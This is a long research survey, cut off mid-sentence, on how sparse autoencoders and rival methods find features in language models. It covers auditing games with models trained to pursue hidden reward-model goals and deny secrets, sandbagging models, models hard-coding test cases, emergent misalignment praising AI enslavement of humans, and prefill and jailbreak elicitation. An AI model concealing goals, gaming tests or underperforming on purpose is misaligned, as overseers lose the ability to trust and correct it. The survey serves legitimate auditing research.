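Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of grouping latents in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Most of them work at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed set of latents serves as coordinates for the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers a different stretch of it. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents partly overlap.

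A test of five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B found dilution, in which several latents divide one curve among them. On the curve for years, some latents responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, while others responded to the decade. No single latent's label describes the whole curve, even if each label is accurate. This may also help explain why SAEs trained from different random starts share only some of their latents, since two dictionaries can divide the same curve in different ways.

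Dilution is a problem for the 2024 method, because latents for distant parts of a curve need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents each for colours, days and temperatures and checked which measures separated the three groups. Cosine similarity did not, but measures based on which latents are active together did. For their search, they used the Ising model from physics, in which $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not:

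$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent is active overall. The number $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents after the model accounts for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, as is often the case for latents at opposite ends of a curve. A strong link of either kind suggests that the two latents belong to the same curve.

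The search recovered curves for temperature, colour and political bias that the researchers already knew about. It also found one they had not identified before, which represents how imprecise or error-prone a measurement is in scientific writing. This is a better example of an unexpected find than the weekday circle, because few people would have thought to collect examples of measurement imprecision. But Bhalla and colleagues present the curve as a hypothesis and report no intervention on it, so whether the model uses it is not yet clear. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary for general readers, adds that the researchers were surprised by how rich and specific the curves were, though they do not say what they had expected.

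A plot can show a smooth curve even if the model uses only certain points on it. Bhalla and colleagues found that the output changed smoothly when they moved activations from Wednesday to Thursday, but Gupta and colleagues found that such changes were smooth only when they intervened close to the output.

Bhalla and colleagues describe searching for curves in a trained SAE as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern of links. Goodfire is developing dictionaries designed to find curves directly.

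### Counting characters to place line breaks

A dictionary contributed more to a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed line width. To predict line breaks in such text, a model has to track how many characters are on the line and judge whether the next word will fit, although its input is tokens rather than characters. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

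The researchers began with an attribution graph for one prompt. Latents for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line fed latents for the number of characters remaining. Those latents, together with latents for the expected next word, promoted or suppressed a line break. Two latents for position were active on the last word of the prompt, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 characters and the other to about 45 to 65. The researchers searched the dictionary and found ten such latents, with overlapping ranges that get wider as the count rises.

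At most counts, two of the ten latents are active, and as one fades the next grows stronger. This suggested that the latents were approximating a smooth curve. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components. Six components accounted for 95% of the variation, and the averages formed a twisting curve in those six dimensions. The ten latents reproduced the curve closely, with slight kinks.

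Interventions showed that the model uses this information. Removing the six dimensions greatly worsened predictions where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the part of the activation that represented the current count with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line.

The dictionary did not show how the model compares the count with the line width, so Gurnee and colleagues used probes to study the weights of individual attention heads. Some heads rotate the curve for one quantity to line up with the curve for the other at a fixed offset, so each of these heads responds strongly when the line is a certain number of characters from its limit. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left. The model represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions,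 so a simple threshold can determine whether the word fits. The researchers also built "visual illusions", sequences of characters that divert the attention of some of these heads and disrupt the count.

Any method of breaking lines at a fixed width has to keep some kind of count and compare it with a limit, so the outline of this mechanism is unsurprising. The new details are the curve and the way the attention heads compare two counts. The comparison is harder to guess than the curve, and researchers found it mostly with tools other than the dictionary.

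Gurnee and colleagues also tried to do without the dictionary before anyone knew the answer, which is rare in this field. They write that they first tried patching and probing without looking at the graph, to test whether the latents were useful, and "did not make much progress". They later realised that they had trained probes for quantities the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They learned from the graph which quantities to look for.

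This supports the argument that choosing the hypothesis is the hard part, but it is only a brief remark in a footnote. The researchers don't say how long they tried or how many probes they trained, and they work at the laboratory that developed the graphs. Another team might have started with the plain character count, for which a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variance. Averaging the activations for each count would then have revealed the curve. The dictionary clearly helped this team, but a more persistent search with probes might also have found the curve.

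The dictionary also made the mechanism look more complicated than it is. A graph with many latents and connections can describe a single curve and a rotation, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax". They found the simpler description by hand, which took a lot of time and was possible only because a character count is easy to measure.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open models, reports SAE latents that respond most strongly at particular positions in a line, much like those in Claude. T-Tech also found that larger models were not always better at placing line breaks. The automatically generated labels for the latents often did not mention their role in counting, so a researcher searching the labels for "character count" could have overlooked them.

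## Contests in which the searchers did not know the answer

The researchers who found rhyme plans and weekday circles without a dictionary already knew what the dictionary studies had reported. A contest can remove that advantage. The organisers train a model to behave in some hidden way, or hide a pattern in a collection of texts, and compare how often searchers find it with different methods. Because the organisers know the answer, they can also count misses and false claims, which is rarely possible for a mechanism that nobody planted. Such contests are therefore the best evidence on whether a probe, a prompt or a data search would have found what a dictionary found. Their main weaknesses are that the searchers know there is something to find and that a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that developed gradually.

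### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The goal concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers people like. Reward models can be biased towards features that don't make an answer better. The researchers wrote fictional documents describing 52 such biases and trained the model on them.

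They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. The model also began to exploit biases they had left out of this training, such as a supposed preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. It had apparently learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models. The researchers also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose this goal when asked.

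*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. Those three could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. The successful teams used SAEs, data searches and attempts to trick the model in conversation, so their success does not show that SAEs were necessary. A data search could have been enough, because the training data contained the documents about the biases. But a team first needed a reason to look for documents about reward models, which an SAE latent or an odd answer from the model could provide. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure does not show which of the two mattered.

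Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tested a cheaper way to get such a lead. They run the retrained model and the original on ordinary web text. At each position $\mathbf{x}$, they compare the scores $\ell_v$ that the two models give to every possible next token $v$:

$$\Delta_v(\mathbf{x}) = \ell_v^{\text{retrained}}(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_v^{\text{original}}(\mathbf{x})$$

One method records which tokens gained most at each position and counts how often each token appears. In models with planted biases, the most frequent tokens were related to more than a third of the biases. The method needs the original model but no dictionary or access to activations, and somebody still has to infer the behaviour from the list of words. In separate tests on models retrained on a narrow subject, an AI agent that did not know the subject guessed it better from these lists than from the output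 of an earlier method that compared activations.

### A latent that was active in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues later used attribution graphs to study the model from the auditing game, but they already knew its goal. They trained a transcoder with 10 million latents on the model's activations, using text that included the fictional documents but no dialogues. In that text, one latent responded almost exclusively to passages about the biases.

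They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, first as dialogues between a human and an assistant and then as plain text. The latent was active in all 100 dialogues but in only one of the plain texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, which relates to one of the biases. Five other latents that they linked to the biases were active in 19% to 100% of the dialogues and in at most 3% of the plain texts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected such latents to be active only where a bias was relevant.

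In the graphs, latents for the dialogue format feed the bias latents. These combine with latents for the topic, such as poetry or law, to promote a particular biased behaviour. Suppressing the bias latents had these effects:

| Biased behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency number 911 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
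| Urging the user to vote, in answer to the same question | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best one-word ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

Unlike in the other cases, most of the support for "chocolate" came from cooking latents that did not depend on the bias latents. The researchers had trained the model directly on the chocolate bias, and the model seems to have learned a separate behavior alongside the general strategy.

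The interventions are good evidence that the latents affect the biased behaviours, but it is less certain that the latents represent the biases in every dialogue. Dialogue was a new kind of input for the transcoder, and a latent may respond to unfamiliar input for reasons its label does not cover. The fictional documents were about AI systems, so the latents might partly represent AI assistants in general. Suppressing them could then weaken the model's habits as an assistant, such as adding unrequested remarks. One check would be to run the transcoder on a model that had learned from the documents but had not been trained to exploit the biases. If the latents were just as active there, the goal would not explain their activity.

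A probe could have shown the same pattern once somebody had named the concept. A researcher could train it to separate passages about the biases from other text, including other text about AI, and then run it on dialogues. But someone looking for a hidden goal might more naturally compare dialogues where a bias is relevant with dialogues where it is not. Suppose the signal has a strength of 12 where the bias is relevant, 10 in the other dialogues and 0 outside dialogue. The probe would learn a threshold of about 11 and classify the concept as absent from the other dialogues, although it is nearly as strong there. Lindsey and colleagues did not need to choose the right comparison, because a latent's activation shows directly whether it is on.

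Marks and colleagues had planted the goal, so finding it was a confirmation. The constant activity is new in outline, since nobody seems to have proposed it for this model, but that grade means less than usual because few people outside Anthropic had occasion to predict how the model worked.

### Secrets that models deny knowing

Human teams cannot repeat a contest once they know the answer, so later contests mostly use AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early contest of this kind, in which agents investigated models with planted problems.

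Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it:

- **Secret word:** the model gives hints about a word such as "gold" but never writes it.
- **Encoded instruction:** the prompt contains an instruction in base64, such as to reply in Polish, which the model follows without revealing what it says.
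- **User's gender:** the model gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, but says it does not know the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model that saw one exchange together with the output of a tool, and then guessed the secret. For the SAE tool, the researchers ranked the latents by

$$\text{score} = \bar{a}\,\log\frac{1}{d}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is a latent's average activation on the chosen tokens and $d$ is how often it is active in general text. The second factor keeps latents that are active everywhere from crowding out more informative ones. (It would also push down a latent that was always active in dialogue, if the general text consisted of dialogues.) The auditor received either the labels of the top latents or the tokens closest to their directions. Tokens generally worked better, since they could state a secret more directly than a broad label.

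On ordinary questions, SAEs helped the auditor in most settings. Latents taken from the models before the secret training helped only with the encoded instruction. They helped there because the original model could already decode some base64. So the SAEs were mostly detecting something the models had learned in that training.

Prompting did better than SAEs when the auditor asked about the secret directly. The auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and the user's gender when it used prefill attacks or made the model write the user's next message instead of its own. SAEs improved on having no tool but did not reach this level. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on the secret, which may leave little for an SAE to find. Almost nothing worked for the secret word because training had suppressed the English word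 so strongly, though prefill attacks worked notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language.

The result depends on how the researchers planted the secrets. In an earlier version of the experiment, they trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations. This left an unusually clear trace in the activations, so methods that read the activations looked unrealistically good. The published version uses ten unrelated examples for every one that teaches the secret.

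The auditor also knew that the model had information about the user's gender, so it would be right half the time by guessing. Both methods failed on the female-user version of this model in the comparison by Kempf and colleagues, where the searchers had no such hint and few of the prompts were suited to revealing the model's assumption. A prefill attack is thus very good at getting an answer to a question the auditor already has, but this contest did not test whether it could suggest what to ask.

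### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditor a harder task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models learned from example conversations and two from documents describing the behaviour, and one model in each pair had stronger training against confessing. The auditor, an agent built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that each model had a planted behaviour but not what kind. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

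With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts at once. The success rate rose to 58.0% when the prompts were passages of raw text for the model to continue, 53.2% when the model had to write the user's next message, and 51.6% with prefill attacks. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model's activations towards honesty did worse than conversation alone, at 22.3%, because the steered models often claimed faults they did not have.

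SAEs helped in one case. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For the version that had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 investigations by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with SAEs. Latents about AI governance and criticism of government had led it to ask about AI policy. Two of the prompting tools each found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations.

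| Planted secret | Prompting | SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of pleasing reward models | The team limited to conversation failed | Among the tools of the teams that succeeded |
| Encoded instruction or user's gender, direct questions | Over 90% | Better than no tool, but below prompting |
| Secret word, direct questions | Mostly failed | Mostly failed |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | 1 of 16 by conversation, 15 of 16 with the best tools | 8 of 16 |
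| Praising only Anthropic researchers' work | 15 of 16 with the best tool | No help |

SAEs sometimes worked better than plain conversation with the model, but they did not clearly beat well-designed prompts in any of these contests. The auditing game comes closest to an exception, though its successful teams also had the training data.

AuditBench may understate what dictionaries can find, for two reasons. It used an SAE that Goodfire had trained on the original Llama model, so a newly learned behaviour might have no latent of its own. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, trained their transcoder on the model they were investigating. The SAE tool also read activations from 50 general questions, which might never touch on the topic that triggers a behaviour.

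The agent also sometimes failed to use what it saw. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE produced a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed up on that latent. But the agent also made poor use of prompting. Raw-text completion required it to write its own passages, and it never used this tool in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it.

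Prompting also has limits, but dictionaries may still miss secrets that prompting cannot reveal. On the models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. In another auditing game, Taylor and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. The team classified only one of the five correctly.

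### Searching collections of text

SAEs have done better in contests over collections of text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether a headline attracts clicks, which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to, or how many stars a restaurant review gives. The correct answers were unknown, but the researchers could test each proposed answer on texts they had not used in the search.

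The researchers turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content, and trained a small SAE on the embeddings. A regression then picked out the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome, and a language model labelled them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks.

The researchers proved how much predictive power a hypothesis can lose through a poor label. Let $Z$ be 1 if a latent is active on a text and 0 if not, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text fits the label and 0 if not, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictive power of the latent is

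$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|$$

and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the label. The two cannot differ by more than $\delta$:

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \le \delta = \frac{1-\min(A,B)}{\min(P(Z=0),\,P(\hat{Z}=0))}$$

Here $A$ is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the latent, and $B$ is the share of activating texts that fit the label. If both are 90%, and the latent and the label each apply to a tenth of the texts, $\delta$ is about 0.11. If the latent has a predictive power of 0.20, its label then has a predictive power of at least 0.09. Researchers can therefore search among the latents first, which takes little compute, and use a language model only for the few that remain.

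Movva and colleagues compared their method with three others. HypoGeniC asks a language model to read examples and propose hypotheses. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its units. BERTopic, an older method, groups texts by topic. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of the three collections, and a hypothesis counted as valid if it was a statistically significant predictor of the outcome alongside the other 19. The costs and times are for the congressional speeches.

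| Method | Valid hypotheses out of 60 | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 45 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 24 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 23 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 20 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

The two methods that rely most on a language model needed a lot of computation even for only 20,000 speeches, because they use the model to check hypotheses against every training text. The SAE processed 114,000 speeches with little computation.

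The researchers marked Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, then tested how well each method recovered the topics. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the SAE scored 0.58, BERTopic 0.48 and the other two 0.15 each. On bills from Congress, the SAE scored 0.67 and BERTopic 0.65. BERTopic is a strong and cheaper alternative when the pattern is a topic. The SAE's advantage was much larger on headlines, where it produced 15 valid hypotheses and BERTopic produced one, because people often respond to how a headline is worded.

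Some of the hypotheses also went beyond earlier research. In a larger run on the speeches, the SAE method produced 33 valid hypotheses, and 28 of them still helped to predict the speaker's party after the researchers controlled for 300 partisan phrases from a well-known earlier study. All 15 valid hypotheses about headlines likewise added predictive power beyond five that another team had found with a language model. This is better evidence of novelty than surprise alone, though it covers only the earlier findings that the researchers chose for comparison. Peng and colleagues, who rely heavily on this study to argue for SAEs as tools of discovery, are the same five people who wrote it.

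### Language models as rival readers

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* applied a similar idea to the outputs and training data of language models. A "reader" model reads each text, and an SAE trained on the reader's activations records which of about 65,000 latents are active. The researchers can reuse this record for any number of comparisons.

Comparing three recent models with nine others took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and at least 25 million with a language model that read the answers in pairs. The difference was smaller for a single pair of models, where the SAE used 0.7 million tokens and the more efficient of two language-model methods used 1.3 million. In the larger comparison, xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions more often than the nine others. For example, when a riddle about eggs in a carton ended by asking about a basket, Grok-4 pointed out that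 the riddle had not mentioned one.

The researchers also planted patterns. They hid ten texts among 990 others, including Croatian texts full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules written in slang. To find them, they measured how strongly any two latents $i$ and $j$ go together:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ are the shares of texts that activate each latent, and $p(i,j)$ is the share that activate both. The measure reaches 1 if neither latent is active without the other, however rare the pair is, so a pattern found in only a handful of texts can stand out. The researchers then discarded pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". The SAE recovered the planted patterns, while a language model that read the whole collection found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts. This is one of the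 clearest wins for an SAE in a contest with a known answer, although the language model had only a simple prompt and a single pass over the texts.

The SAE lost its lead in comparing models once Kempf and colleagues improved the language-model method. They also criticised the original measure of success, which was the difference in how often a behaviour appears in two models' answers. Suppose a behaviour distinguishes the two answers on a share $f$ of prompts, and a share $a$ of those point to the model that the hypothesis names. The measured difference is then

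$$f\,a - f\,(1-a) = f\,(2a-1)$$

In one test, the hypothesis that a retrained model gave harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of prompts, so it would score 3.4%. A hypothesis that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time, barely better than chance, would get the same score. The rare harmful advice is much more important to anyone checking a model's safety.

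The two methods also produced different descriptions of that behaviour. The language model's description was advice that was unethical or dangerous, while the SAE's was more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. Both may be accurate, but a reader can plainly see what is wrong only from the language model's description.

### Why a pattern in text is not yet a mechanism

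None of these contests over text was about how a model works inside. Movva and colleagues hypothesize about readers, politicians and restaurant customers, and an SAE applied to Grok-4's answers describes what Grok-4 writes, not the internal steps that produced it.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* examined a sample of 10,000 examples used to train Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Latents for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for hope in the responses. The pattern came from responses to maths problems that contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". A language model that searched the same data missed this. Anyone who searched the documentation would have found it, because the people who built the dataset had specified the phrase as part of the format.

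The researchers then tested what Tulu-3 had learned by giving it new prompts. It used the phrase most readily when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes used it for programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, never used it. These tests showed that the pattern in the data also appeared in the model's behaviour. To identify the mechanism, someone would have to find which activations in Tulu-3 carry the information about parts and characters, and show that changing them makes the phrase appear or disappear.

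## Features found by comparing a model before and after training

One way to narrow the search for a mechanism is to look only at what a round of training changed. Researchers run the same texts through a model before and after the training, and a dictionary turns each activation into latent values. They then rank the latents by how much their average value rose or fell:

$$\Delta_i = \overline{f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{after}})} - \overline{f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{before}})}$$

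Comparing a model before and after training is one form of model diffing. Researchers choose the models and the texts but don't have to name a concept, so the ranking of features can include something nobody was looking for. The dictionary may be learned from the original model alone, on the assumption that training mostly strengthens or weakens what the model already represents. It may also be a crosscoder, a dictionary learned from both models at once.

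### The toxic persona

In February 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on insecure code made OpenAI's GPT-4o misbehave in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The model gave dangerous advice, praised Nazis and wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The training data paired 6,000 requests for simple code with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a larger set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an innocent reason, such as a security course.

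Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause at OpenAI. They produced the same effect with wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then took an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the GPT-4o base model, and searched in four steps:

1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment through the original chat model and nine misaligned versions, ranked the latents by their average increase, and kept 1,000.
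2. They strengthened each of these in the original model and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment.
3. They increased the strength for each of the 40 as far as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and kept the ten with the greatest effect.
4. They read the texts that activated those ten most strongly.

The latent with the greatest effect was tenth in the original ranking. In ordinary text it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats to jailbreaks, so the researchers labelled it "toxic persona". In 93% of pairs, it responded more strongly to a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character than to another kind of jailbreak. This supports the word "persona", since a latent for harmful requests in general would not separate the two kinds so well. Several of the other nine latents responded to sarcasm.

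Strengthening the toxic-persona latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. The second result is the more independent test, because the researchers had selected the latents for causing misalignment when strengthened, not for suppressing it when weakened.

The researchers suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious or sarcastic characters who are more likely to give it, so the model also picks up those characters' other habits. To test part of this, they strengthened the toxic-persona latent in the original model without fine-tuning it. The model then predicted every set of incorrect advice better and almost every set of correct advice worse.

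The toxic persona latent does not explain all of the bad behaviour. Different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour, and none matched the effect of any single latent. Strengthening the toxic persona latent made illegal suggestions more common but not factual errors, though a sarcasm latent could produce those errors.

### Use as a warning sign

Wang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models and found that the change in the toxic-persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. When they mixed good and bad training data, the latent increased substantially with as little as 5% bad data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

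The latent was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception on other tests. In another experiment, fine-tuning on answers written by people made some models incoherent and mildly misaligned, with little activity in the latent. The researchers think this had a different cause, but a developer who monitored only this latent would have missed the problem.

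A developer also has to know which latent to watch. The original ranking used prompts that people had written after they knew about the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked the latents using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor could read a hundred labels in an afternoon, so this is good evidence that the method can produce a useful lead. The auditor would still have to realise that a latent for sarcasm in fiction mattered in a model trained on car advice, and then confirm it by testing the model's behaviour.

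### Who had proposed a persona

There is an unusually good record of what people expected about emergent misalignment itself. Before publication, the discoverers showed researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *On Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi's collection of reactions from that week, quotes Owain Evans, one of the discoverers, as saying that researchers found the real results highly surprising. But the discovery did not involve a dictionary. The team had asked a model trained on insecure code whether it was aligned with human values, noticed that it rated itself poorly, and tested whether the rating was accurate.

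People proposed the persona explanation almost at once. thezvi quotes Anders Sandberg, who suggested that the model was playing a persona that fitted its new direction, and the commentator Roon, who wrote that chatbot personas come from characters in the original training text. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the model was adopting the most obvious persona consistent with the data or inverting its old one. In April, two months before the OpenAI study, Evans (2025) gave much the same account in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*. In this account, insecure code is more likely to come from a malicious assistant than an aligned one, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. Nothing in the data counteracts this, and the change spreads to the whole persona.

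*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* offered a rival explanation, that fine-tuning had broken the model's inhibitions and moved it back towards the text predictor it had been. The post compared the model only with the original GPT-4o, not with versions trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training was not generally misaligned at first but became so after fine-tuning on bad advice. Even this post had begun with the hope of finding a single "misalignment" feature that researchers could measure and turn down.

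| Claim | Earlier proposals | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona | Commentators in February 2025, Evans in April | Confirmation |
| Sarcastic characters contribute as well as toxic ones | Apparently none | New in detail |
| The persona latent rises before tests show misalignment | Apparently none | New in detail |

Later work has mostly built on this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that four unrelated subjects share a small set of persona directions, which the model already has before fine-tuning. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) agrees that training shifts the assistant towards darker characters but argues that a breakdown in how the model represents personas also contributes.

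The search for these features has become less open. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts OpenAI's method and takes the 200 latents per subject that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. The researchers then choose among these by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation and sarcasm because earlier studies had found them important. This is a sensible way to study a known mechanism, but it makes an unexpected one easier to miss.

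### Directions from averages

Simpler methods found similar directions at about the same time. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who took the difference between a misaligned model's average activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues had to know about the misbehaviour and sort answers by it, but they did not have to suspect a persona.

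Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait. An automated procedure generates answers with and without the trait, and the difference between their average activations gives a vector that can be used to strengthen, suppress or monitor it. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) treats these vectors and OpenAI's latents as two ways of defining one persona direction. Researchers can use a persona vector to test whether a model has become more malicious, for example, but they first have to think of testing for malice.

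Reading the models' written reasoning may have been the most direct alternative to using the dictionary. Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, by rewarding incorrect answers. In that text, some of these models described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or took on names from well-known jailbreaks. Anyone who read enough of it could have arrived at the persona explanation without looking inside the model.

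Wang and colleagues nevertheless say that they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions. As with the failed probes in the line-break study, the researchers already had a dictionary and give no details of how hard they tried the alternatives. They also call their case relatively straightforward, since they already knew the behaviour, could measure it easily, and were studying a brief, narrow round of training.

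Researchers can also compare activations without a dictionary or sorted answers, as Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues did in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). They ran 10,000 random texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words and added them to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what it would write.

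An AI agent received the results for 33 fine-tuned models without being told what any of them had learned. After asking each model five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. The gap was proportionally larger for details, which the first agent identified well for 30% of models and the chat-only agent for 1%.

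In this contest the searcher did not know the answer, so the result is stronger evidence for a simple method than the average-difference studies of misalignment are. But the contest did not include a dictionary. The method also seems better at revealing what the training data was about than how it changed the model's character. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks" and "investments". By contrast, OpenAI's ranking identified something that code, health and car advice had in common. A fair comparison with that ranking would average the plain differences over several subjects, so that the effects of the subjects tended to cancel out.

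The traces also depend on narrow training. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer identify the aim reliably, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace.

| Method | What researchers had to supply | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked SAE latents | Two models and prompts that reveal the behaviour | A list of candidate concepts to test |
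| Soligo and colleagues' direction | Answers sorted by whether they were misaligned | One direction for misalignment |
| Persona vectors | A description of a trait | A direction for that trait |
| Plain activation differences | Two models and random text | Words and sample texts related to the training data |

### Crosscoders and false "new" latents

Anthropic researchers introduced crosscoders for comparing models in 2024, partly to find additions that a dictionary from the original model might lack. A crosscoder computes one value $f_j$ for each latent but gives the latent a separate direction in each model:

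$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} \qquad\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent's direction in the base model has a length of about zero, the latent appears to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the sparsity penalty can push this length to about zero even when both models have the concept.

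One cause is shrinkage. In a simplified case, suppose the base model's activation contains an amount $a$ of a concept and the latent reconstructs an amount $r$ of it. Training minimises

$$(a-r)^2 + \lambda r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a concept with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model is reconstructed with strengths of 1.5 and 0. The concept therefore looks new in the chat model, although the base model already represented it a fifth as strongly.

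The other cause is that one concept can split into two latents, one for each model. The penalty for a shared latent is $\lambda f_j(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, and the total is the same for two separate latents with the same activity and directions. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in the same direction.

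To detect both problems, they measured how much of each "chat-only" latent they could find in each model's activations $\mathbf{x}^m$:

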